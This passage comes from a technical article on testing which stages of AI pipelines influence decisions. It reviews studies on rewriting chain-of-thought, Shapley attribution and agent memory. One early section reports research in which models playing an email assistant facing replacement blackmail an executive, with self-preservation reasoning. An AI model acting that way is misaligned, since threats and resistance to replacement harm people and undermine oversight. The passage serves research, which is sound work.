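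Reusing the same random draws is also difficult with hosted models, because their replies can vary even at temperature zero. Averaging over fresh runs is more practical for most testers, but it measures what the system tends to do after the rewritten step, not what happened in a particular run.

### Writing the new text or sampling it

The replacement text can also come from the stage itself. The tester restores the system to its state just before the stage wrote a passage, has the stage generate the passage several more times, and uses the versions that differ in the relevant way. Text sampled this way is something the system would plausibly write, which may not be true of a sentence the tester composes.

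*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on models' reasoning in a simulated office. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to company email. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe and replace Alex, and that the same executive is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of these by hand, took some from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different run, and sampled others from the model at the point of insertion.

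Sentences from outside the run mostly changed the blackmail rate very little. Sampled ones had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail altogether. Macar and colleagues also checked how often the model simply carried on as before in the text immediately after the insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
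| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, sampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model's own sentences from other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so fitting the context seems to matter more than matching the model's style. Sampled sentences may also be more specific. For example, the sampled sentence "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea just before it, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. But handwritten edits don't always understate influence. In mathematics the order reversed, and the model disregarded handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

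Sampling, like the influence measure Jaques and colleagues used, can only test differences that the stage itself produces. Mahale's remedy is to report how often a redrawn step changes at all, because a zero effect from a step that never changed is "the absence of a measurement".

Sampling is therefore the better method for studying how the system behaves in normal operation, because it shows how much the ordinary variation in stage 2's reports affects the final decision. A handwritten edit is still better for testing an employee's corrections.

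### Ideas that come back

A stage can also restore what the tester removed. If the tester deletes stage 2's sentence about the invoice date, stage 2 may make the same point two paragraphs later, and the decision will stay the same even if it depends on that point.

Macar and colleagues developed a measure for this in the blackmail scenario. They used four reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 new continuations from each sentence. To measure an idea's persistence, they regenerated the sentence expressing it and searched the new text for the closest match to the original. If the match was close enough, they repeated the process from there. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds before it disappears.

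Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove and lasted only about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues then measured how much the distribution of final actions changed in runs where the idea never returned. For self-preservation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two possible actions, both equally likely, 0.003 would be a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. All sentence types had fairly similar scores on a simpler measure that allowed the removed idea to return.

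The way runs were selected may partly explain the high score for plans, because a run that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. The same selection makes the low score for self-preservation more convincing, since runs that never again mention self-preservation should, if anything, be less likely to end in a threat.

The finding is about the sentences in the reasoning and may not apply to the motive behind them. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so a concern for survival could have influenced the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive.

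Influence can also be spread across many sentences, each with little effect of its own. In another experiment, a smaller model answered exam questions after a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they found reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied opening portions of different lengths from that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each. This is the same comparison as giving stage 3 an unflagged claim file with a report about the flagged one. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump, so changing one sentence at a time could have missed most of the effect.

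### When the answer survives a planted error

When the later steps are run again, a model may recover from a change to an earlier one. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how well nine open reasoning models do this. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. These included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. They then sampled eight continuations from each altered text.

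In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models had a good chance of finding the answer again from the question. The results don't show how they would do on problems near the limit of their ability.

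In untouched reasoning, about 15% of the models' sentences expressed doubt about what came before. That share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering also lengthened QwQ-32B's reasoning, by 16% after a wrong step and by 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph. A tester who records only the final answer would miss this, so the length of the later text is worth recording too.

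Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It halved the share of sentences expressing doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, though a check of 100 paraphrases found that they kept the content. Paraphrases are the usual control for new wording, and this result suggests they should keep the original's hedges.

Models can also recover without acknowledging the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in the reasoning of three older models and distinguished corrections the model acknowledged from silent ones. All three models recovered more often when the error added 101 to a number than when it added 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more acknowledged corrections and fewer silent ones, but most of the additional recoveries in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were silent. How often a model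 seems to bypass its reasoning therefore depends partly on which error the tester plants.

Silent corrections seem to be much rarer when nobody has planted an error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in unedited reasoning and found them only where the model had probably seen the question in training.

### A misreading: Project Ariadne

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, then re-ran the later steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted nearly identical answers as violations, treating them as evidence that the reasoning had not affected the answer.

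Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports an audit of only 30 reasoning traces, with a violation rate of 0.767, or 23 of the 30. With so few traces, the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 88%. The rates by subject were 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These can't all come from the same 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12, for a total of 35 before counting mathematics.

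In one case, the reversed step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that such answers come from what the model learned in training and that the written steps are "Reasoning Theater". This is plausible for well-known facts. The difference between science and mathematics also fits earlier tests, in which models depended more on written steps when they could not easily get the answer without them. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that rewriting this agent's first step is not a reliable way to control it.

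But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. To do that, it had to process the reversed step and respond to it. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the agent used the original first step. The agent may have ignored that step, or it may have relied on it and corrected the error when the step was reversed.

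Another run could separate these explanations. The tester would plant the same reversed step and resample any later sentence that corrected it or restated the original premise, until the sentence did neither. If the answer still did not change, the agent would be reaching it some other way. If the answer changed, the written steps mattered, and the original result depended on those corrections or restatements. To find out whether the original first step affected the answer, the tester would also need to remove it without planting an error and keep its content from returning.

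Such runs would be most informative on questions about invented people or companies. The model can't have learned those answers in training, so it has less prior knowledge that could override a planted premise.

### Edits that change how the model works

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) raises a more general objection, that an edit can change the process it is meant to measure. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, add three-digit numbers step by step, typically producing text like "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". In this example, they changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next result became 641, as it should if the model uses the edited number. The result changed as expected in only 21.1% of 256 such texts.

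The model appears to rely on its written sums in ordinary runs and to draw on other information when a sum looks wrong, although that figure alone suggests that it mostly ignores what it wrote. Kang and colleagues then controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. They recorded attention patterns on other, unedited additions and imposed them on the edited texts. The rate at which the model gave the result that followed from the edit rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from edited additions, the rate was 14.7%, so merely imposing a pattern does not explain the rise.

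So a small effect after an edit may understate how much the system uses its unedited text. This objection is hard to dismiss, and most testers can't run the attention experiment because they have no access to the model's internals. But the evidence for it comes from simple additions, mostly in one model, that the model might well do without writing anything down, so it is unclear how large the problem is elsewhere.

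In the same experiments, however, when Kang and colleagues changed both copies of 511 to the same wrong number, the model followed the edit every time, even though the original numbers were still in the prompt. Much of its resistance to edits seems to have come from the disagreement between the two copies, which is another reason to make an edited report consistent throughout. This is only a partial remedy because the report still contradicts the claim file, and changing the file as well would no longer test the report alone.

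Kang and colleagues also show why counting unchanged answers is a poor measure. They let the model continue freely after an edit and classified 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 44 and carried it through to a wrong answer in 2. In the other 14, it reached the right answer by adding a compensating step or overriding its own sum. The open corrections and the carried-through errors both suggest that the model was using the text, but counting unchanged answers would group the corrections with the overrides.

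*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four large open models were only modestly better than chance at reporting such edits, even when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning. Irrelevant sentences were the easiest to locate. These results ease the worry that a model will recognize a test and deliberately behave differently, but they are less reassuring about the Brown result, because a model may process a passage differently without being able to report that anything is wrong. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models returned to their usual answer after an insertion without identifying the text as foreign.

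### A procedure for the insurer

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the sentence about the invoice date in stage 2's risk report contributes to refusals of the water-damage claim. The tester restores stage 2 to the moment before it wrote that sentence and lets it continue 200 times. The tester then leaves out of the comparison any version that still mentions the date at that point. If every version mentions it, the tester has to write a replacement by hand and should say so when reporting the result.

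Suppose 100 versions leave the date out. The tester lets stage 2 finish each report and then runs stage 3, keeping no later output from the original run. A handful of versions would not be enough, because an event with a true probability of one half happens at least three times in four attempts 31% of the time (Bulut, 2026, *It's the Problem, Not the Path*).

Each run also needs the same length limit as the real system. Bulut cut off two small models' reasoning at various points and gave them a fixed number of tokens to finish. Apparent breakthroughs often occurred where the remaining work became short enough to fit the limit. Only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs showed a large advantage from the earlier reasoning that a longer fresh attempt could not match.

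The tester next checks whether the invoice date reappears in the rest of each report or in what stage 3 wrote before deciding. Suppose it reappeared in 80 of 100 runs because stage 3 found it in the claim file. Of those 80 runs, 76 ended in refusal, as did 8 of the other 20, for a total of 84 refusals.

To measure the noise floor, the tester keeps the original sentence and runs everything after it another 100 times. If 90 of those runs end in refusal, removing the sentence lowered the refusal rate by 6 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15. This result doesn't show that the sentence matters for this claim, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

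Only 40% of the 20 runs without the date ended in refusal. The gap between 90% and 40% may not be the sentence's true effect, because stage 3 may have left the date out when it was already likely to approve the claim. To check, the tester can mask the invoice date in the claim file and run both versions of the report again. Stage 3 can then get the date only from the report, so a large difference in refusals would show that it uses the sentence when it has no other source for the date.

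## Dividing influence among several stages

In the last example, stage 3 could still find the invoice date in the claim file after the date disappeared from the risk report. Another report can also serve as a backup, so a tester who removes reports one at a time may conclude that none of them matters.

Suppose the insurer has two analysts in stage 2. Analyst A checks the invoice, analyst B checks the customer's earlier claims, and each writes a report that may flag the claim. Stage 3 refuses any claim with at least one flag, and both analysts flag the water-damage claim. If the tester removes only A's report, stage 3 still refuses the claim because of B's flag. Removing only B's report doesn't change the decision either. Neither report appears to affect the decision when tested alone, but removing both changes the refusal to an approval.

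The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each report's effect over the orders in which the reports could arrive. With no reports, stage 3 approves the claim. If A's report arrives first, it causes the refusal and gets a credit of 1, and B's report then adds nothing and gets 0. If B's arrives first, the credits are reversed. Each report's average credit is therefore 0.5.

With n reports, the value of report i is

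φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other reports, |S| is the number of reports in the group, and v(S) is the refusal rate when stage 3 receives only that group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the reports in S come before report i. The values always add up to the difference between having all the reports and having none.

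*MeClear* (2026) proves the general case for an agent's stored memories. If each of r memories can cause the same loss on its own, and together they cause no more, deleting any one of them changes nothing, while the Shapley values divide the loss equally among them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a system in which every agent has an identical clone, so removing one agent at a time gives every agent zero credit.

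But a Shapley value of 0.5 doesn't tell the customer what would happen if an employee withdrew one flag. The analysts get the same values under a rule that requires both flags for a refusal:

| | Either flag is enough | Refusal requires both flags |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A's report | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B's report | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

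Under the first rule, the employee has to withdraw both flags to get the claim approved, while under the second, withdrawing one is enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first case to argue that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy, since a model that adds nothing to an identical one still gets half the credit. The results for each group of reports are therefore worth publishing along with the averages.

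### The cost of testing groups

Exact Shapley values require a result for every group of reports, and n reports form 2ⁿ groups. A pipeline with nine reports has 512 groups, which takes 102,400 runs if the tester runs each of 200 claims once per group. Removing the reports one at a time takes 2,000 runs, including those with nothing removed. *SkillShapley* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating Shapley values assume that testing a group takes little computation, but here every test requires running the agent again.

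A tester can reduce the number of runs by sampling some of the orders. Twenty random orders of nine reports involve at most 162 groups, which could still require 32,400 runs at 200 runs per group.

Removing one stage at a time is a rough substitute for calculating exact Shapley values. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared the two methods for groups of four models, using four datasets and four ways of combining the models' work. The correlation over 64 comparisons was 0.66, and removal almost always gave the lower figure, as one would expect if the models often duplicated each other's work.

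The tester can check for redundancy with fewer runs by removing all the reports at once. If that changes far more decisions than the single removals do in total, some of the reports are probably redundant with each other. The tester can then remove the reports in pairs. Nine reports form only 36 pairs, but this will miss redundancy among three reports when any one of them is enough to preserve the decision.

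### Changing one agent's output at a time

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, rank the agents in a system by how much the final output changes when an agent's own output does. They run the system normally on a sample query. For each output in that run, a language model writes a replacement that is as different as possible but still a valid response to what the agent received. The system continues from the replacement, and the method compares the new run with the original:

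score = 0.6 × (change in final output − w × change in the agent's output) + 0.4 × change in the sequence of agents

The method measures a change in text by converting both versions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculating the distance between them. The weight w is the share of the run that remains, including the current agent. In a chain of three agents, w is 1 for the first and 1/3 for the last. If an agent runs several times, the method uses its highest score.

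Subtracting the second term corrects for the size of the edit, but it also favours late agents. Suppose an edit of size 0.6 changes the final output by 0.5. The expression in brackets is −0.1 if the edited output came from the first of three agents and 0.3 if it came from the last. Giloni and colleagues found that late agents had more influence in fixed chains. They found the same with their comparison method, so the formula probably doesn't fully explain the result.

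The score also has no noise floor, so an agent can get a positive score just because the final output was worded differently. For the insurer, counting changed decisions would be better than measuring embedding distance, because a refusal letter and an approval letter may share most of their wording.

Analysing a run with J agent calls requires up to J(J + 1)/2 calls, including those that write the replacements. The longest analysis in the study covered 13 calls and took about 24 minutes. At that rate, analysing 15 sample queries with 70 calls each would take nearly a week. The method therefore analyses sample queries in advance and gives each new query the ranking of the sample query it most resembles.

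Giloni and colleagues tested the rankings on 30 generated systems with 230 functions in total. Nobody knew the true rankings, so they trained a statistical model on 150 ordinary runs for each function to predict the final output from the agents' behaviour, and treated its ranking of the agents as correct. *CAIR*'s top agent matched the model's 76.1% of the time, and its complete ranking matched 29.3% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agent's output can predict the final output in ordinary runs without affecting it, just as the risk report can match the decision in the insurer's records.

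The rankings did have a practical use. Running toxicity filters on only the top-ranked half of the agents cut response time by 27.7% compared with filtering every call, while the rate of non-toxic output fell by 4.8%. But because the method changes one output at a time, analysts A and B would both score low on the water-damage claim.

### Influence on the decision and influence on success

That score counts any change in the final output, whether for better or worse. Most other methods record only whether the system succeeds, so a stage can score badly on them because it has a lot of influence, all of it harmful.

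Planning seems to be such a case in *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), which tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with a small model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. Adding planning therefore clearly affected the answers, lowering accuracy by about three percentage points on average. On 100 arithmetic problems, the system with all five components solved 24%, while a version without planning or memory solved 43%.

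Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, measure success in a way that does allow for redundancy. They studied MetaGPT, a system whose agents write specifications and designs before they write code. They divided these intermediate texts into 12 features, such as the requirement statement, the programming language and the data structures. For each problem MetaGPT had solved, they used a language model to plant a realistic error in one feature, then ran the system again. If the code still passed its tests, they planted errors in two or more features together to find the smallest sets that made the code fail.

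Twelve features form 1,585 sets of up to five, but the method allows only 100 runs per problem. To reduce the number of runs, it skips any set that contains a smaller one already known to break the code. It also assumes that if an error changes later features without breaking the code, planting errors directly in those later features won't break it either. This is doubtful because an agent may adjust a design to an earlier mistake and keep it sound, whereas a planted error makes the design faulty. The search may therefore miss some sets that break the code.

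A feature gets one point for each problem in which an error in that feature alone breaks the code, a quarter of a point for belonging to a pair, and a ninth for belonging to a trio. Analysts A and B would each get a quarter of a point, whereas removing one analyst at a time would give them nothing.

Lyu and colleagues tested three models on four programming benchmarks. The requirement statement and the data structures ranked among the top five features in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Of the smallest breaking sets that included the requirement statement, 97.1% contained nothing else. For the programming language, that share was 21.2%. In the remaining sets, the wrong language broke the code only when another feature was wrong too.

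Lyu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from subtle incompatibilities between features that look correct separately. Redundancy seems a better explanation. If the code works with an error in either feature but fails with errors in both, one correct feature is enough. An incompatibility between a wrong feature and a right one should have appeared when the researchers altered just one.

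The ranking was useful for repairs. Improving the three highest-ranked features fixed 73.6% of 216 failures, compared with 27.8% for three random features and 39.4% for the three longest. Removing low-ranked features sometimes saved many tokens with little loss in performance, but the loss was larger on hard problems. With GPT-4o-mini, removing the four lowest-ranked features reduced the number of programming-contest problems solved by 9%.

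### Changing a step in a failed run

Starting from failures raises a different problem, which is that a run may have several errors or several possible repairs.

For each step in a failed run, *CausalFlow* has a language model propose three corrected versions. A step counts as responsible if at least one of its corrections leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) this way, with rates ranging from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school arithmetic.

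These figures are probably too high. Only the programming tasks had tests that could be run on the repaired result. On the others, a language model predicted or judged the outcome. When people checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks, they confirmed 91% and 86% of the ones they could judge. The prompt for writing corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing that answer lowered the success rate per correction by 21 points on the web-search questions and 6 points on medical browsing, but not on arithmetic or programming. The programming totals are also inconsistent, since the paper lists 523 successes and 488 failures among 947 problems.

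Some of the repairs may also be due to chance. If a failed run would succeed 20% of the time when re-run from a given step, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time, even if the correction has no effect. Comparing each correction with the same number of plain re-runs would show how much of the repair rate is due to chance.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Magentic-One, in which a coordinating agent instructs others that browse the web or handle files. When the coordinating agent gets stuck, it makes a new plan, so one failed run may contain several attempts. For each attempt, *DoVer* uses a language model to guess which step went wrong and rewrite the plan or instruction at that point. The system then resumes three times from its saved state, and at least two of these runs must succeed. If each run had a 20% chance of success, this would happen only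 about 10% of the time.

A guess is validated if at least two of the runs succeed. It is refuted if the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two runs but get little closer to the answer, and partly validated if they do get closer. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
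| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On arithmetic problems in another agent framework, 49.0% of the runs succeeded.

The inconclusive category is a good idea that could be used in other tests of reports. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. A tester who looked only at the final answer might have concluded that the agent ignored its instructions or that the guess was wrong. After Ma and colleagues added the missing tool, the method could repair that run.

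They also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, so looking for a single responsible step may make little sense. People also find it hard to identify such a step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures in which human annotators had named the faulty step, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain.

The opposite situation is harder to detect. If a run contains two errors and either alone would cause failure, the run still fails when only one is corrected. *DoVer* would then count a correct guess as refuted, and *CausalFlow* would find neither step responsible. As with the two flags, the tester would have to correct both errors at once to see their effect.

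### When a stage is worth running

The effect of leaving out a stage also depends on what the earlier stages have produced. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to predict this effect for each task. Their main system has a planner, two executors that solve the task separately, a verifier and a summarizer. They ran every task with the full system and again with single stages left out, and called an omission safe if it did not lower the score. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict safe omissions from the text the earlier stages had written.

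They prove that these labels can't be determined from logs of full runs without further assumptions, much as the insurance auditor couldn't tell from the saved files whether stage 3 had used the risk report.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the full system solved 63 of 100 programming tasks. Always skipping the verifier reduced this to 61. In both lost tasks, the executors had written the same faulty code and the verifier had corrected it, so agreement between two reports is a poor reason to skip the stage that checks them. The learned method skipped the verifier on the 57 tasks where both executors' programs passed the available tests, skipped the summarizer on the other 43, and solved 63 tasks in total.

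The reported 31.2% token saving is hard to reconcile with the other results. Skipping the verifier on the 58 tasks where both programs passed saved 12.9%, and skipping the summarizer on all 100 tasks saved 17.0%, a total of 29.9%.

Xu and colleagues tested skipping only one stage at a time. If the verifier and the summarizer can both correct the same error, each will look safe to skip. The method never skips both on the same task, so one of them can still correct the error, but an engineer who read the results and deleted both stages would remove both chances to correct it.

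### The stage to blame and the stage to fix

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* reports a case where improving the stage that caused the most failures backfired. The agent handles retail customer-service requests in four stages. A query rewriter clarifies the request, a planner works out what the customer wants, a router chooses a tool (such as one that cancels an order), and a response generator writes the reply. GPT-4o-mini runs all four stages in the main experiment.

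Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reference output for every stage. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the agent's outputs with the references and gave each a severity s between 0 and 0.99. The failure score adds these up across the stages:

F = −Σ log(1 − s)

A severity of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0, so a few serious errors dominate the score. To find each stage's contribution to failure, the experiment replaced that stage's output with the reference, reran the later stages and measured how much F fell. It then tried to repair the stages one at a time by adding five examples to the prompt, each showing an input, the stage's wrong output and the right one.

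| Stage | Fall in F with the reference output (500 tasks) | Change in F with correction examples (111 other tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | 0.357 | −0.191 |
| Planner | 0.817 | −0.043 |
| Router | 1.018 | +0.243 |
| Response generator | 0.589 | −0.024 |

The router contributed most to failure, yet it was the only stage that the examples made worse. The effects of repairing the router and the rewriter differ by a statistically significant amount, but the rewriter's improvement alone is not significant after correction for multiple tests. With Qwen3-32B, the examples raised F by 0.683 at the router and lowered it by 0.659 at the rewriter. With Llama 4 Scout, they barely changed F at the router and lowered it by 0.402 at the rewriter.

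Part of the 1.018 arises because F includes the router's own severity. Replacing the router's output with the reference removes that severity even if nothing later improves. The response generator has no later stage, so its whole 0.589 arises this way. The ranking therefore mixes how poor each stage's output was with how much damage it did to later stages.

The study also measures an indirect effect by comparing two worlds. In both, the stages before the router produce reference outputs. The router runs again on these better inputs in world A but keeps its original output in world B. The later stages run again in both, and the indirect effect is F(A) − F(B). For the router, this effect averaged −1.014, so F was lower on average when the router could respond to the better inputs. The effect was clearly negative in 98.2% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32B and none with Llama 4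 Scout.

The paper attributes this to later stages adapting to the usual errors of earlier ones. Correcting the router would then disrupt that adaptation, while correcting the rewriter makes smaller changes in wording that the later stages can handle. As evidence, the paper notes that the examples harmed the two models with high percentages but not the third.

Three models are little evidence for such a pattern, and the percentages, which show that the router's output improved when its inputs did, don't clearly measure adaptation. If later stages had come to rely on the router's errors, cleaner output should have made results worse, but this happened in only 2 of the 500 tasks. It is also unclear how the adaptation would arise, since all four stages are calls to the same general-purpose model.

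A simpler explanation is that the examples made the router worse. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent's first tool choice was right in 42 of the 111 tasks before the change and 37 after it. With Qwen3-32B, the number of correct first choices fell from 22 to 12 of 49. The router makes that choice before the response generator runs, so the response generator can't have caused the drop. All five examples showed serious mistakes in choosing a tool, and they came from a set of tasks in which GPT-4o-mini had chosen the right tool 97.6% of the time. Examples of such rare mistakes may have been a poor guide to the test tasks, where GPT-4o-mini was right only 37.8% of the time.

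The repair results come from a single benchmark and cover only the agent's first action, though the router also ranked first in a diagnosis of 37 airline tasks. The scores depend on a model judge, and when GPT-4o rescored 50 of the tasks, agreement between the judges was good overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.772 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but alpha was only 0.128 for the router. The paper attributes the low router value to both judges giving most router outputs nearly the same high severity, which leaves little variation for measuring agreement. On the test tasks, F closely followed whether the agent chose the right tool, so the harm at the router is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

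Replacing the router's output with the reference on the test tasks lowered F by 2.007, more than any other change did. Similarly, an employee who corrects one report fixes that case without changing the stage itself. Adding past corrections to the stage's prompt changes how it handles every later case, so the insurer would have to test that separately.

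## Which reports agents use and which they ignore

Adding past corrections to a prompt is one way for an agent to carry experience into new cases. Some agents do this automatically. They store what happened on earlier tasks and add the most relevant parts to the prompt for each new one. The stored text may be a raw record of every observation and action, or a few lines of advice that a model condensed from several attempts. The agent seems to depend much more on the raw records than on the advice, though someone who wants to know what the agent has learned will probably read the advice because it is short and clear.

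### Records and summaries of past work

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience in four agent frameworks and measured how many tasks the agents still completed. The nine test environments ranged from science questions to online shopping, and the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the summaries, damaged some of their words or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols.

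One of the frameworks, G-Memory, gives a team of agents reference records collected in advance, records of the team's own work, and summaries. Running on Qwen3-235B, it produced these results on 134 household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation:

| Change to the stored experience | Chores completed |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| The team's own records emptied | 71.6% |
| Reference records replaced with unrelated ones | 47.8% |
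| Summaries replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

The team completed one fewer chore when the summaries were replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when the reference records were replaced. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records lowered the rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Summaries also mattered little in the single-agent frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly with its original summaries, and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

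ReasoningBank stores only summaries. Removing them lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents respond to superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The invented system B behaved similarly, becoming stricter whenever it received a risk report, almost regardless of the rating.

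The comparison may understate how much the content of summaries can matter. Zhao and colleagues describe damage that could reverse a causal relation or replace a verb, but their published example only drops a few words and inserts error markers, so most of the advice stays readable. The advice is also generic, such as refining a search that keeps returning unrelated results, which a capable model hardly needs. Specific advice that is plausible but wrong would better test whether an agent follows what it reads.

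The published example of an unrelated record, however, is misleading. The question is where someone's father was born, but in the record an agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that copied this behaviour would do worse than one with no example. Emptying the records also lowered performance on most tasks, so bad examples can't explain the whole difference.

As in the removal tests, success rates can hide influence, and there are signs that they did here. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that agents completed without summaries but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, they attributed 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the type of website, to advice that distracted the agent from its goal. In one case, a customer wanted to know the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent cited a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total is visible,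 and reported the total from the list.

Without the tip, the agent opened the details of another order and gave an answer that was marked correct, although a different published example dates that order to May 2023. Whichever answer was right, the agent apparently acted on the tip.

### Plans and stated reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether driving models use the reasoning they write just before they act. The models describe a traffic scene, choose a manoeuvre and then plan the car's path. The researchers built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from recorded drives, and trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different parts of the data missing. The vehicle data were the car's current state, recent path and route.

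The open-loop score compares the planned path with what the human driver did. For the closed-loop score, the plan controls a simulated car. Both scores in this table cover the next three seconds.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and vehicle data, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
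| Images and reasoning, no vehicle data | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Full version, with the decision in its reasoning swapped | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The first four rows compare separately trained models and show that a model can learn to plan equally well without reasoning. A model trained to write reasoning might still use it, and the last row tests this directly. Song and colleagues replaced the manoeuvre in the full version's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model plan the path. The closed-loop score fell by only 0.21 points. If following the wrong manoeuvre lowered the score by 20 points on average, a drop that small would mean the model followed it in about 1% of scenes. Some wrong manoeuvres, such as slowing down slightly, might lower the score much less over three seconds, so counting how often the path matched the new manoeuvre would be more informative.

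Song and colleagues also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned manoeuvre reversed, but the written reasoning still supported the original direction. In a version of the model with extra training, this contradiction appeared in every output they inspected. That version directed 19% of its final-layer attention to the reasoning while planning, so attention to a text is a poor sign that the text controls the decision.

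Plans that an agent writes at the start of a long task are harder to test, because the agent keeps writing about them. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan before its second action in each of 80 ALFWorld chores. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange that produced the plan. They then compared the model's internal states before each action using cosine distance, which is zero when two states point in the same direction.

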